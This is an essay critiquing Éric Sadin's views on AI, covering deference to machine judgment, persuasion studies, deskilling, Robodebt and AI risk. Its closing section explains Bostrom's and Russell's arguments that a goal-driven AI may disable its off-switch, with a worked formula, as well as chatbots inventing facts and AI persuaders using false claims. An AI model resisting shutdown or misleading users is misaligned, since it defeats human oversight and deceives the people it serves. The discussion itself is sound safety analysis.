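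### Text without an author

Sadin calls machine text an "anti-language" and *thanatologos*, from the Greek for death and speech. He told Libération that a chatbot follows each word with the one that has most often come after it in past usage, so it tends to repeat what people have already said. In his view, human speakers work by association, each connecting thoughts differently, and nobody knows what they will say a moment from now. Sadin believes the freedom of language lies in this unpredictability, and he expects people surrounded by machine text to lose it.

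The technical part of Sadin's account is too simple. A chatbot takes account of the conversation so far, not just the last word. It often picks at random among several likely words, and its makers train it further by rewarding good answers. The random choice also undermines the contrast with human speech, because a chatbot's exact words are unpredictable too. Unpredictability is not enough to make something free, since dice are also unpredictable.

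The introduction to Sadin's book contains a better argument, about speaking in one's own name. If a widow received a kind letter from a neighbour and learned a month later that a chatbot wrote it, she would be right to feel that he hadn't quite written to her, because he had signed his name to thoughts he never had. This would be true even if he would have written a worse letter himself. The argument applies to condolences, testimony, promises and school essays, where readers want to know what a particular person thinks. It doesn't apply to a great deal of other text, such as a notice about a water meter, where nobody minds who drafted it. Sadin weakens the argument by applying it to everything a chatbot writes.

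### Words that sell

Chatbots also address people, a business Sadin calls "linguistic capitalism". He told Libération that the companies want to earn subscription revenue from machines that speak in people's place, and to create a close, continuous bond between each person and an assistant. The assistant infers from a person's writing which words will move them, and uses those words mainly to get them to buy things.

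An AI assistant could advertise the same mattress differently to two people who ask why they sleep badly. One writes anxiously and at length about his children and his job, and the assistant gently suggests that he deserves a better mattress. The other asks for figures and gets a table that ranks the same mattress first. The driverless car in Sadin's 2016 book had to guess from a passenger's face, but these users supply the information themselves. Neither user sees what the other was told, so a consumer group would struggle to find the advertisement, let alone complain about it.

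But the two aims conflict, because a subscriber who suspects that the mattress company paid for the advice has a good reason to cancel. Sadin asserts that selling is the main purpose without showing which chatbots do it. Only persuasion experiments can measure how well such wording works. Sadin also worries that people use chatbots as psychological coaches and submit to them, a danger that does not depend on selling, and he says that some of these relationships have led to suicides.

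Sadin extends the diagnosis to images and jobs. He says that soon nobody will know the origin or nature of an image, and that people without common points of reference will stop understanding one another. His example is the generated video of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu in a Gaza turned into a new Riviera. Hardly anyone can have taken it for news, but it made a whim look like an option. On work, Sadin argues that new jobs won't replace the old ones this time, because more than 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services and people have no further sector to move to. That figure fits France or the United States, but services account for only about half of all jobs worldwide.

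### The authority of a chatbot that invents facts

Chatbots still sometimes invent court rulings or books and present them in the same even tone as real ones, and most users have heard about this. Sadin developed the idea of aletheic power, the authority to state what is true, for systems that people considered more exact than themselves. It isn't obvious that a system known to make things up can have this authority.

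There is a good case that AI can't keep its authority to state the truth once it is known to invent things. Drivers trusted route planners because the routes worked, and authority that rests on a record should disappear with the record, as it does for a witness caught inventing things. AI companies themselves tell users to check the answers. *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that generated statements aren't true or false in the way human ones are, because the machines can't anchor themselves in reality through perception. If the machines aren't asserting anything, they can't be stating truths. Sadin almost concedes the point in a passage reproduced by À contretemps, where he writes that true and false will become obsolete and give way to a "fantasmatic" atmosphere, which a power to state the truth could hardly survive.

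The best answer on the other side starts from Ellul's observation that exposing a computer's mistakes doesn't shake its authority. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which is where they are least able to recognise a made-up answer. A tenant might ask how much notice her landlord must give her, and the chatbot might give a number of weeks and cite a section of the law. To check this she would have to find the law and understand it, and if she could easily do that she wouldn't have asked. So she relies on the answer when she writes to the landlord, even though she sincerely believes that chatbots are unreliable.

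As with software that ranks job applicants, the second answer is stronger where mistakes take longer to appear. The tenant may discover her mistake only if her landlord has a lawyer. But the power that remains is more limited than the one Sadin described in 2018, because she doesn't have to believe the chatbot. She only has to find its answer good enough to act on and too much trouble to check. This power may be harder to resist, because Sadin's usual remedy is to defend doubt and the tenant already has plenty of doubt.

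### Abilities that come back

Sadin claims that people never regain what they give up on a large scale, except for a few fiercely determined individuals and groups. His fable of the nightingales blames laziness for the loss. The birds who take up the automata announce that they will have time for other things but never say what, and Sadin's moral is that a comfortable corner of the nest always wins. His thesis would be more plausible if he explained the loss by the effect of automation on listeners. A male nightingale sings to attract a mate and keep rivals away, and listeners learn nothing about him from a song that any bird can order from a machine. The same may be happening with letters of application. If most applicants generate theirs, employers learn little from a good letter and stop reading closely, so an applicant who still writes her own gains nothing by it. She may well give up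 too, even if she is not lazy.

Sadin introduces the thesis while discussing William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist who wanted everyone to cultivate their talents through craft. Morris is a fair test of it. Tapestry weaving had nearly disappeared from England when he taught himself from an old French manual in 1879. His firm wove tapestries for decades and sold them to rich people. This fits Sadin's exception, because the English in general could weave no better than before.

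Hebrew is much harder to reconcile with Sadin's thesis. Jews had stopped speaking it as an everyday language by about the fourth century, and hardly anyone grew up with it again until the 1880s, when parents and teachers in Palestine began raising children in it. About nine million people speak it today. Sadin's thesis rules out such a large-scale return of an ability that almost an entire people had given up.

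Hebrew returned as a spoken language under favourable conditions, though only after about fifteen centuries. Jews had never stopped reading, praying and writing in it, so teachers had something to work from. Immigrants from many countries needed a common language, schools insisted on Hebrew, and no machine could speak it for them. If most people stopped writing, books and some practised writers would survive, but the need to write might not, since a chatbot could always do it for them. Sadin could more easily defend a weaker thesis, that people don't regain an ability as long as something convenient does the work and no institution requires them to have it.

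### A ban, and who would pass it

In October 2025 Sadin told Libération that people had two or three years left to insist on a say in their own affairs. After that, he thinks, automation will be too firmly established to undo. In the introduction to the book, he asks whether politicians responded to ChatGPT by calling for an outright ban on such techniques, and he plainly thinks they should have.

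Sadin calls regulation a great illusion. In the Green Left article, he argues that the promise that the law will prevent the worst excesses is part of the sales talk, and that most lawmakers are dazzled by "digital innovation" and worn down by lobbyists. He also criticises artists' organisations for demanding that AI companies pay for the works they use. He says that asking for payment means accepting that machines should acquire creative abilities.

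Sadin has a point, because a translator who licenses her books for AI training is also helping to replace herself. But she may need the money, and turning it down won't remove her books from the training data. The ban he proposes has a worse problem, because it is inconsistent with his view of legislators. He thinks they are too dazzled and weak to regulate chatbots, yet they would have to pass the ban, and lobbyists would fight it much harder than they fight a labelling rule. The changes that Alombert and colleagues discuss, such as chatbots that don't say "I", would be far easier for any parliament to pass.

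More practically, he proposes that each sector draw up a charter with a few minimal demands, nationally and internationally, without waiting for a law. *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ends with a guide to action with seven demands, which he treats as non-negotiable, and seven types of action. Hollywood's screenwriters won something similar in 2023. The studios accepted a contract that bars them from requiring a writer to use AI, because the writers could stop work together and had done so for nearly five months.

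### The counter-summit in Paris

Sadin tried to start a mobilisation of this kind on 10 February 2025. Heads of state and technology executives had come to the Grand Palais in Paris for the French government's AI summit, and that afternoon he held a counter-summit, "For a humanism of our time", at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres away. The national journalists' union, the SNJ, organised it with him through Éric Barbier, a reporter at *L'Est Républicain* who follows generative AI for the union. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A.* (2025), an advance notice, announced about twenty speakers in the presence of the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo. Pillaudin's *Sommet IA* (2025), a report for *Le Quotidien de l'Art*, reported about thirty participants.

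The AI counter-summit's programme had seven themes: the environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. Nineteen organisations of artists, translators and authors backed the event in the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), a statement against the plundering of works, insecure employment and cultural impoverishment. Sadin wanted people to describe what AI had done to their own jobs, because he thinks that engineers and entrepreneurs who explain it are judging their own work.

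Some of the testimony was usefully specific. In *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025), from the American broadcaster VOA, Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at the French employment service, said that generative AI now answered emails from unemployed people with lists of cut-price subcontracted jobs, and that the service used AI to make staff work faster while meeting fewer needs. Marie Vairon, who leads a postal workers' union, described "Lucy", a conversational robot that handles some 300,000 calls a month at the postal bank. According to Pillaudin, the actor Vincent Elbaz said that scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating, and admitted that he acted in films that used AI for some scenes.

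Larizza's account supports Sadin better than most of his own examples, because she described a change that had already happened to people who can't go elsewhere. But not all the speakers wanted refusal. Stéphanie de Vanssay, who advises a teachers' union on digital matters, sounds closer to Alombert than to Sadin. She said that pupils were using chatbots "whether we like it or not" and that teachers urgently needed to explain how and why to use them.

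The event got some press coverage. Pillaudin gave it a section of an article on culture at the official summit, and regretted that nobody from contemporary art had come. VOA quoted five union representatives but didn't mention Sadin. He wasn't the only organiser of opposition that week. Three days earlier, a group of French civil-society organisations had launched Hiatus, a coalition against the mass deployment of AI, with its own manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025). Before the event, Sadin said that people in Mexico City, Berlin and Tokyo had asked him to support similar events. In October he told Libération that a crowd had come to what he called a world first, but that the enthusiasm had since died down.

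### Refusal and politics

Navarro likes *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* but suspects that Sadin no longer really believes in the demands at the end. He also thinks that Sadin sometimes idealises a humanist past. Navarro says the old French school taught children to think but also disciplined them like military recruits, and some teachers had pupils use their rulers as rifles.

Sutherland takes a more serious objection from David Forest, that Sadin comes close to the anti-politics of the technology companies. Those companies have long told people that an individual with the right device can do without institutions. Sadin's refuser gives up the device, but he seems to do without institutions as well. Deleting his chatbot frees his evenings, but the bank still scores borrowers, and the applicant who writes her own letter still competes with people who have a chatbot write theirs.

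Sadin could point to the counter-summit as evidence that he wants more than to be left alone. He organised it with a trade union and filled it with other people's testimony. He could also point to *Faire sécession* (2021), where, as Ouellet explains, he asks for public money to support self-governing collectives, somewhat like the camps from which French protesters have blocked building projects. He also wants taxes on financial transactions and large companies' profits.

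He has another reply in his latest description of who drives automation. He rejects the fashionable term "technofascism" as simplistic and describes a coalition of four interests: technology companies want profits, politicians see the future of capitalism in digital innovation, businesses and public bodies want to cut costs, and billions of people enjoy the convenience. This coalition is more believable than the alliance he described in 2018, because its members don't need to share a philosophy. It also makes refusal political, since ordinary users belong to it and could withdraw. They would have to do so in large numbers, however, and Sadin says little about how they might organise.

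Ouellet compares Sadin's secession with the "Great Refusal" of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, and asks how people who have withdrawn from society could rebuild one. Sadin's collectives need state money, but he never analyses the state and dismisses its politicians as out of touch. Ouellet doubts that local goodwill could resist global companies without a national government's support.

Irénée Regnauld, in his book for La Fabrique, calls total refusal "often powerless". Environmental protesters can occupy a giant reservoir, but digital infrastructure is spread across many places. One French group counted about fifteen local campaigns against data centres by December 2025. Regnauld welcomes them but thinks they won't be enough unless people also challenge the choices that make the data centres necessary. He proposes, among other things, a right not to digitise certain activities and to take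 others back out of digital systems. Under such a right, an unemployed woman could insist that a person answer her email. She would be refusing on her own, but the law would support her and a paid member of staff would have to reply. Somebody would first have to persuade legislators, whom Sadin has given up on, to create that right.

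## What studies show about deference to machine judgment

Sadin supports his account with examples, such as Waze, the L'Oréal mirror and Amazon's warehouse signals, and almost never with measurements. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured a good deal of what he describes. His account contains at least four claims that they can test:

- People follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.
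- They follow it more readily than advice from a person.
- Speed and fluency make them check less.
- After relying on a machine, they judge less well without it.

An experiment that records only whether people followed a machine's advice can't show that Sadin is right about why they followed it. A clerk may follow the advice because he believes it, because checking it is a nuisance, or because his manager told him to. His behaviour looks the same in each case, but aletheic power, strictly, covers only the first.

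### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known earlier findings seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to tie their payment to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business-school applicants would do in their studies. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily in a model than in a person.

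Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise. The researchers measured the weight of the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 70 kilos, is told 80 and settles on 75 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In the photograph experiment, people gave the same advice an average weight of about 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people.

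Most of the difference between Logg's and Dietvorst's results comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm fail. Logg's participants hadn't, and those in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't were much readier to bet on the model than those who had. Expertise matters too. National-security professionals in Logg's research gave the algorithm little weight and were less accurate as a result.

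Dietvorst's participants stopped trusting a computer's forecasts after it made mistakes, which is at odds with Ellul's remark that people keep trusting a computer even after a ridiculous mistake. But the participants saw the right answers soon after the forecasts. Where mistakes stay hidden, as they do in hiring, people have no reason to lose the high initial trust that Logg measured.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

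Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the first claim by giving people a chatbot secretly set to be wrong about half the time. The test used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT in the same window. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. Participants who had access to it opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the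 time if it was wrong.

A later online experiment with 450 people added payment and feedback. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
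| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the problem. The gap between the last two columns is large by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's *h* of 0.81 in the first experiment). Across all their studies, with 1,372 people, those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time.

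That is strong evidence that people follow wrong advice, but the harm was smaller than the figure of four in five suggests, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. In the first experiment, participants took a wrong answer from it on about 42 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong (they consulted it on 52.8 per cent and followed it in 79.8 per cent of those cases). Yet they scored only 14 points lower than people working alone, so roughly two-thirds of the borrowed answers probably replaced an answer that would also have been wrong.

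Nor was it foolish to consult the thing. If the chatbot is right a fraction *p* of the time, and people follow it as readily as they did here, they do as well as people without it when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8,

which gives a *p* of about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time would have done these participants no harm on average. With the bonus and feedback the sum comes out differently, because people who were trying hard solved 64.2 per cent on their own and gained nothing from a chatbot that was right half the time.

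People may have followed the chatbot because they believed it or because doing so was less trouble, and there is some evidence for both. People with access to the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers, although half of what it told them was false, and those who reported more trust in AI followed its errors more. This suggests belief, but Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, when people who had just relied on the chatbot had a motive to say that they trusted it. The evidence for convenience is that a 20-cent bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. But the feedback also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, so it may have weakened their belief while the money made them work harder, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

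A student interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software-engineering students rely on AI, didn't fully trust the AI but thought it "has better knowledge than me". Other students felt ashamed of relying on it instead of on what they knew, and the researchers thought that this left them with less reason to stop. Sadin replaced the shame Günther Anders described with contentment, but Anders's account seems to fit these students better.

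The puzzles did not include hesitation as a response, though Sadin values it highly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were earning money for accuracy. Following AI is usually rational, according to the paper, so it is hard to call reliance a mistake. Giving up the option of not answering is easier to criticise, and it is closer than any puzzle score to what Sadin means by the loss of doubt.

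### What people hand over to Claude

Nobody in these experiments had much at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how people use a chatbot of their own accord, in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supplied the data and employed two of the paper's four authors, and Claude models graded the conversations.

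The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for those in which users handed over a moral judgment or an action that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to a partner. They graded each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

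In the clearest cases, users asked what to say to someone they were in love with, sent Claude's text word for word, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Only 0.018 per cent of conversations contained direct signs that users had acted against their values. That must be an underestimate, because people who regret a message may not go back to the chatbot to say so.

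These users asked for instructions, often repeatedly, rather than receiving orders unprompted. They also liked the result, at least at first. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, while those in which users had acted against their values got much less. Some users clearly believed Claude was superior, told it that it knew better than they did, or called it "Master". Severe cases of such deference were much rarer than severe distress, but conversations with more of it also showed more signs of actual harm.

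Sadin could fairly say that the low rates don't refute him, since Sharma and colleagues define the harm differently. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs are false or if her judgments and actions don't fit her own values. Deferring to a machine or losing a skill isn't enough. For example, they don't think someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost any power. By that definition, a driver who follows her phone's directions home every evening for a year wouldn't count as disempowered.

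The grading is also rather loose. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. They published their prompts, so others can repeat the analysis on a different chatbot, though not on these private conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, the risks increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, and the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed.

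### Machines against human persuaders

No group in Shaw and Nave's experiments received wrong answers from a person, so the experiments can't show whether people defer more to machines than to other people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared machines with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

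In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, 56 elite debaters by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus they could donate to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3.

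Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans, but it needn't have had any special authority to achieve this, because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. A person with enough time and a good memory could in principle have made as many claims. Logg's participants, by contrast, gave the same advice more weight when it came from an algorithm.

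This also counts against Sadin's idea that chatbots sell by tailoring their words to each user. The AI in the policy experiments had instructions to supply information. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. An assistant designed to sell mattresses might therefore do best by giving every user the same figures.

One conversation also had little lasting effect. Among participants asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The human persuaders' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero, as was the AI's effect on a new request for a donation. These results may not apply to people who use a chatbot every day, since they measure the effect of a single conversation.

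### Speed and fluency

Sadin says that fast systems leave people no time to examine what they are told. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, 485 people took the puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds for each. Those with the time limit solved fewer puzzles. But when they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for people without a time limit.

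The pooled analysis appears to support Sadin more, since time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people would adopt the chatbot's wrong answer rather than override it with the right one. However, this comparison leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then got the puzzle wrong. Time pressure made such failures about 8 percentage points more common and successful overrides about 12 points less common, so most of the drop in correct answers came from people's own mistakes, and the share who adopted the chatbot's answer can have risen by only about 4 points.

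The persuasion experiments give Sadin better support because they varied how quickly the AI responded instead of how long the human had to think. The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made only about 12 checkable claims and did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. Since the restriction changed speed and length together, it is unclear which mattered more.

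Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether long, rapid messages had left people too little time to object. They reasoned that the AI's effect would then have faded faster than the human persuaders', but it didn't. The explanation may still be right, but testing it would require an experiment that slows the AI without shortening its messages.

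The effect of fluency is harder to separate from the effects of everything else a chatbot does. In a Wharton Executive Education account of his research (2026), Steven Shaw says that AI gives confident answers on every subject and rarely indicates that a question is outside its area. A doctor asked about a tenancy will usually send the patient to a lawyer. No chatbot in Shaw's experiments gave hesitant answers, so the experiments don't show how much checking such answers would have encouraged.

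### Skill after the machine is gone

The best evidence on the fourth claim comes from medicine, and it conflicts. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

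This looks like the loss that Sadin and Stiegler describe, but the study compared only two three-month periods, and the patients may have differed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

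| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, though three of the experienced doctors had improved and three had got worse.

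Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the loss of ability may be temporary, which would count against Sadin's thesis that people seldom regain an ability they give up. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. In that case, their results can't show what reliance does. Some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* predicts that some doctors will distrust the software after seeing it make mistakes and that others will defer to it against their own better judgment, an error that psychologists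 call automation bias.

All of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they had the AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) deals with the different case of people who never learn a skill. It found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them, though the pattern varied with the students' age and with supervision. According to the paper, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought no comparable decline, because students who used them still had to work out what to calculate. This finding is more relevant than any hospital study to the school that has to decide about a writing assistant, and it favours Sadin's advice to wait.

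### Robodebt

People in all of these studies were free to ignore the machine, but Australians who received a letter from the Robodebt scheme were not. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation, which did not involve AI, to claim back welfare payments. The calculation took a person's income for the year from the tax office, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

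Suppose a woman earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has a record of 13,000 dollars for the year, which the system averages to 500 a fortnight. If the rules (simplified here) let her earn 150 a fortnight and cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that, the system calculates an overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = 175 dollars a fortnight. Her debt over the 13 fortnights on benefits comes to 2,275 dollars, although she owes nothing.

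Before Robodebt, officials had treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under the scheme, the woman had to disprove the debt herself, often with payslips from years earlier. If she couldn't, the government could send debt collectors or take her tax refund. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

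Some recipients probably assumed that the agency must be right, and paid. Many others knew the figure was wrong, and some of them campaigned under the name "Not My Debt". There were doubts inside the government as well. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. The scheme continued because ministers and senior officials wanted the savings and the people with doubts had no power to stop it. Sadin's coercive grade describes the recipients' position accurately, but his explanation of why people submit to machines doesn't fit this case, because the letters would have worked even on people who trusted no computer. Recipients had only one welfare agency to deal with, whereas someone turned down by a bank that relies on a SCHUFA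 score is free to try elsewhere.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund it had taken. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected some 751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme crude and cruel. Sadin's advice to defend one's doubt would have done little for the recipients, who had doubted the letters from the start. It took four years, but they got their money back through the courts, under the kind of laws he thinks it naive to rely on.

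## Delegated judgment or autonomous goals

The Robodebt calculation did what the Australian government had set it up to do. The best-known warnings about AI concern systems that do something their makers never wanted, and Sadin dismissed those warnings in his 2016 book.

### The warnings of 2014

In 2014 several scientists and industrialists, including Stephen Hawking, said that AI might one day wipe out humanity. At the end of his chapter on AI, Sadin describes their fear that a machine could keep improving, become fully autonomous, and set out to exterminate the people who made it. He calls this a fantasy because it gives technology a "libidinal instinct" and turns the machine into a jealous rival consumed by destructive violence.

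Sadin thinks the reality is less spectacular and more malicious. Silicon Valley's outlook leaves the human race alive but does away with "the human figure", the person who judges and acts. People hand their old prerogatives to systems that supposedly order the world better, for their own good and in return for a life free of their imperfections.

Sadin gives his reasons earlier in the chapter, where he argues that people have always imagined technology as a stronger double of man. He finds this habit in *Frankenstein* and in the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who from 1948 wanted to build a machine that worked like the brain. The programs that beat the world's best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 encouraged the habit by setting a machine against a man. Sadin treats these feats as partly folklore. Companies were using AI to do particular tasks much faster and more reliably than people,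 not to beat them in contests, and a program can take over a loan officer's work without any hostility toward him.

This was fair as a criticism of the newspapers. Sadin took his Yann LeCun quotation, about people and machines working together, from a 2016 article with a headline about whether a malevolent AI could destroy humanity.

But two of Sadin's statements in the same chapter fit badly with the dismissal. He says that AI can act without prior human approval, and that with machine learning, programmers no longer fully determine a system's behaviour. Anyone who accepts both statements has reason to ask what such a system might do that nobody wanted. In Pizarro Contreras's summary, Sadin even holds that many partial intelligences together produce something that computer scientists, politicians and capitalists did not foresee. These claims could have led him to the serious version of the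 warning, which does not require a jealous machine.

### An argument that needs no hatred

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 too. He argues that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goal is, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims. He adds that gaining resources, learning more and staying in operation usually help a system achieve almost any goal. His best-known example is a system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will towards people, but they are an obstacle to its aim because they use materials that could become paperclips and because they might turn it off.

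Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, uses a humbler machine in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot that someone has sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off. Suppose it succeeds 90 per cent of the time when people leave it alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off first, and disabling the switch would cost it one percentage point of success in lost time. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. If it disables the switch, it succeeds in 89 per cent. In general, disabling the switch pays when

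*p* × *s* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of being switched off, *s* the chance of success otherwise, and *c* the cost of disabling the switch. Coffee doesn't appear in the formula, so the same reasoning applies to a robot that waters plants.

Sadin's objection works against arguments that assume a machine with passions, but Bostrom and Russell assume only a machine that selects effective means. Sadin himself supplies this main premise when he defines AI as a mode of rationality that tries to optimise any situation.

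Their argument proves less than many people think. A system may never identify an act that would be useful to it. People can also raise *c* by training the robot with a large penalty for touching the switch, or by watching it closely enough to catch it. A program that works on one small task for ten minutes has little use for extra resources. A disabled switch would lead to the end of humanity only through many further steps, all of them disputed. Russell thinks the problem can be solved by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that a person reaching for the switch gives the machine a reason to stop. Sadin asks people to defend their own doubt, so he should find this approach appealing.

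### A robot that recharges first

Andler and Khamassi (2025), in a French work drawing on philosophy and cognitive science, *IA, quo vadis ?*, come close to Sadin's conclusion without his contempt for the question. They think the fear that AI will become superhuman and use its intelligence to subjugate or eradicate people is exaggerated. But they expect that, within years or decades, people may have to deal with AI they call *surpuissante* (superpowerful). Such a system would far surpass today's in some respect without resembling human intelligence as a whole. Its answers would prove correct, but nobody could have found them unaided or could explain where they came from. People would lose control of it because they didn't understand it. This resembles Sadin's aletheic power, except that the answers really would be better than anyone else's.

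Andler and Khamassi also examine the word "autonomous". Philosophers have long told roboticists not to use it, since a designer always sets the goal. A chess robot, for example, can't decide to watch a game instead of playing. But some newer robots choose their own sub-goals. A robot given the goal of becoming unbeatable at chess may decide to recharge its battery first, then practise handling the pieces, and only then play.

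Recharging is harmless, but it is the sort of step Russell has in mind, since staying in operation would serve nearly any goal. Andler and Khamassi write that AI would seem truly dangerous only if it were fully autonomous, with final goals of its own, but the coffee robot example suggests that sub-goals can be enough to make it dangerous.

Andler and Khamassi explain well why engineers give machines the freedom to try things their makers hadn't thought of. Hard tasks require it. In a maze with its exit to the north, for example, the only way out may first lead a long way south. If the programmer rewards robots for getting closer to the exit, the ones that go south score badly and no robot ever gets out. A bonus for trying new routes solves the problem. But some of the things machines try will be unwelcome. A robot told only to move an object as fast as possible may throw it and break it.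 Andler and Khamassi adopt Russell's point that such risks grow with the freedom people give a machine.

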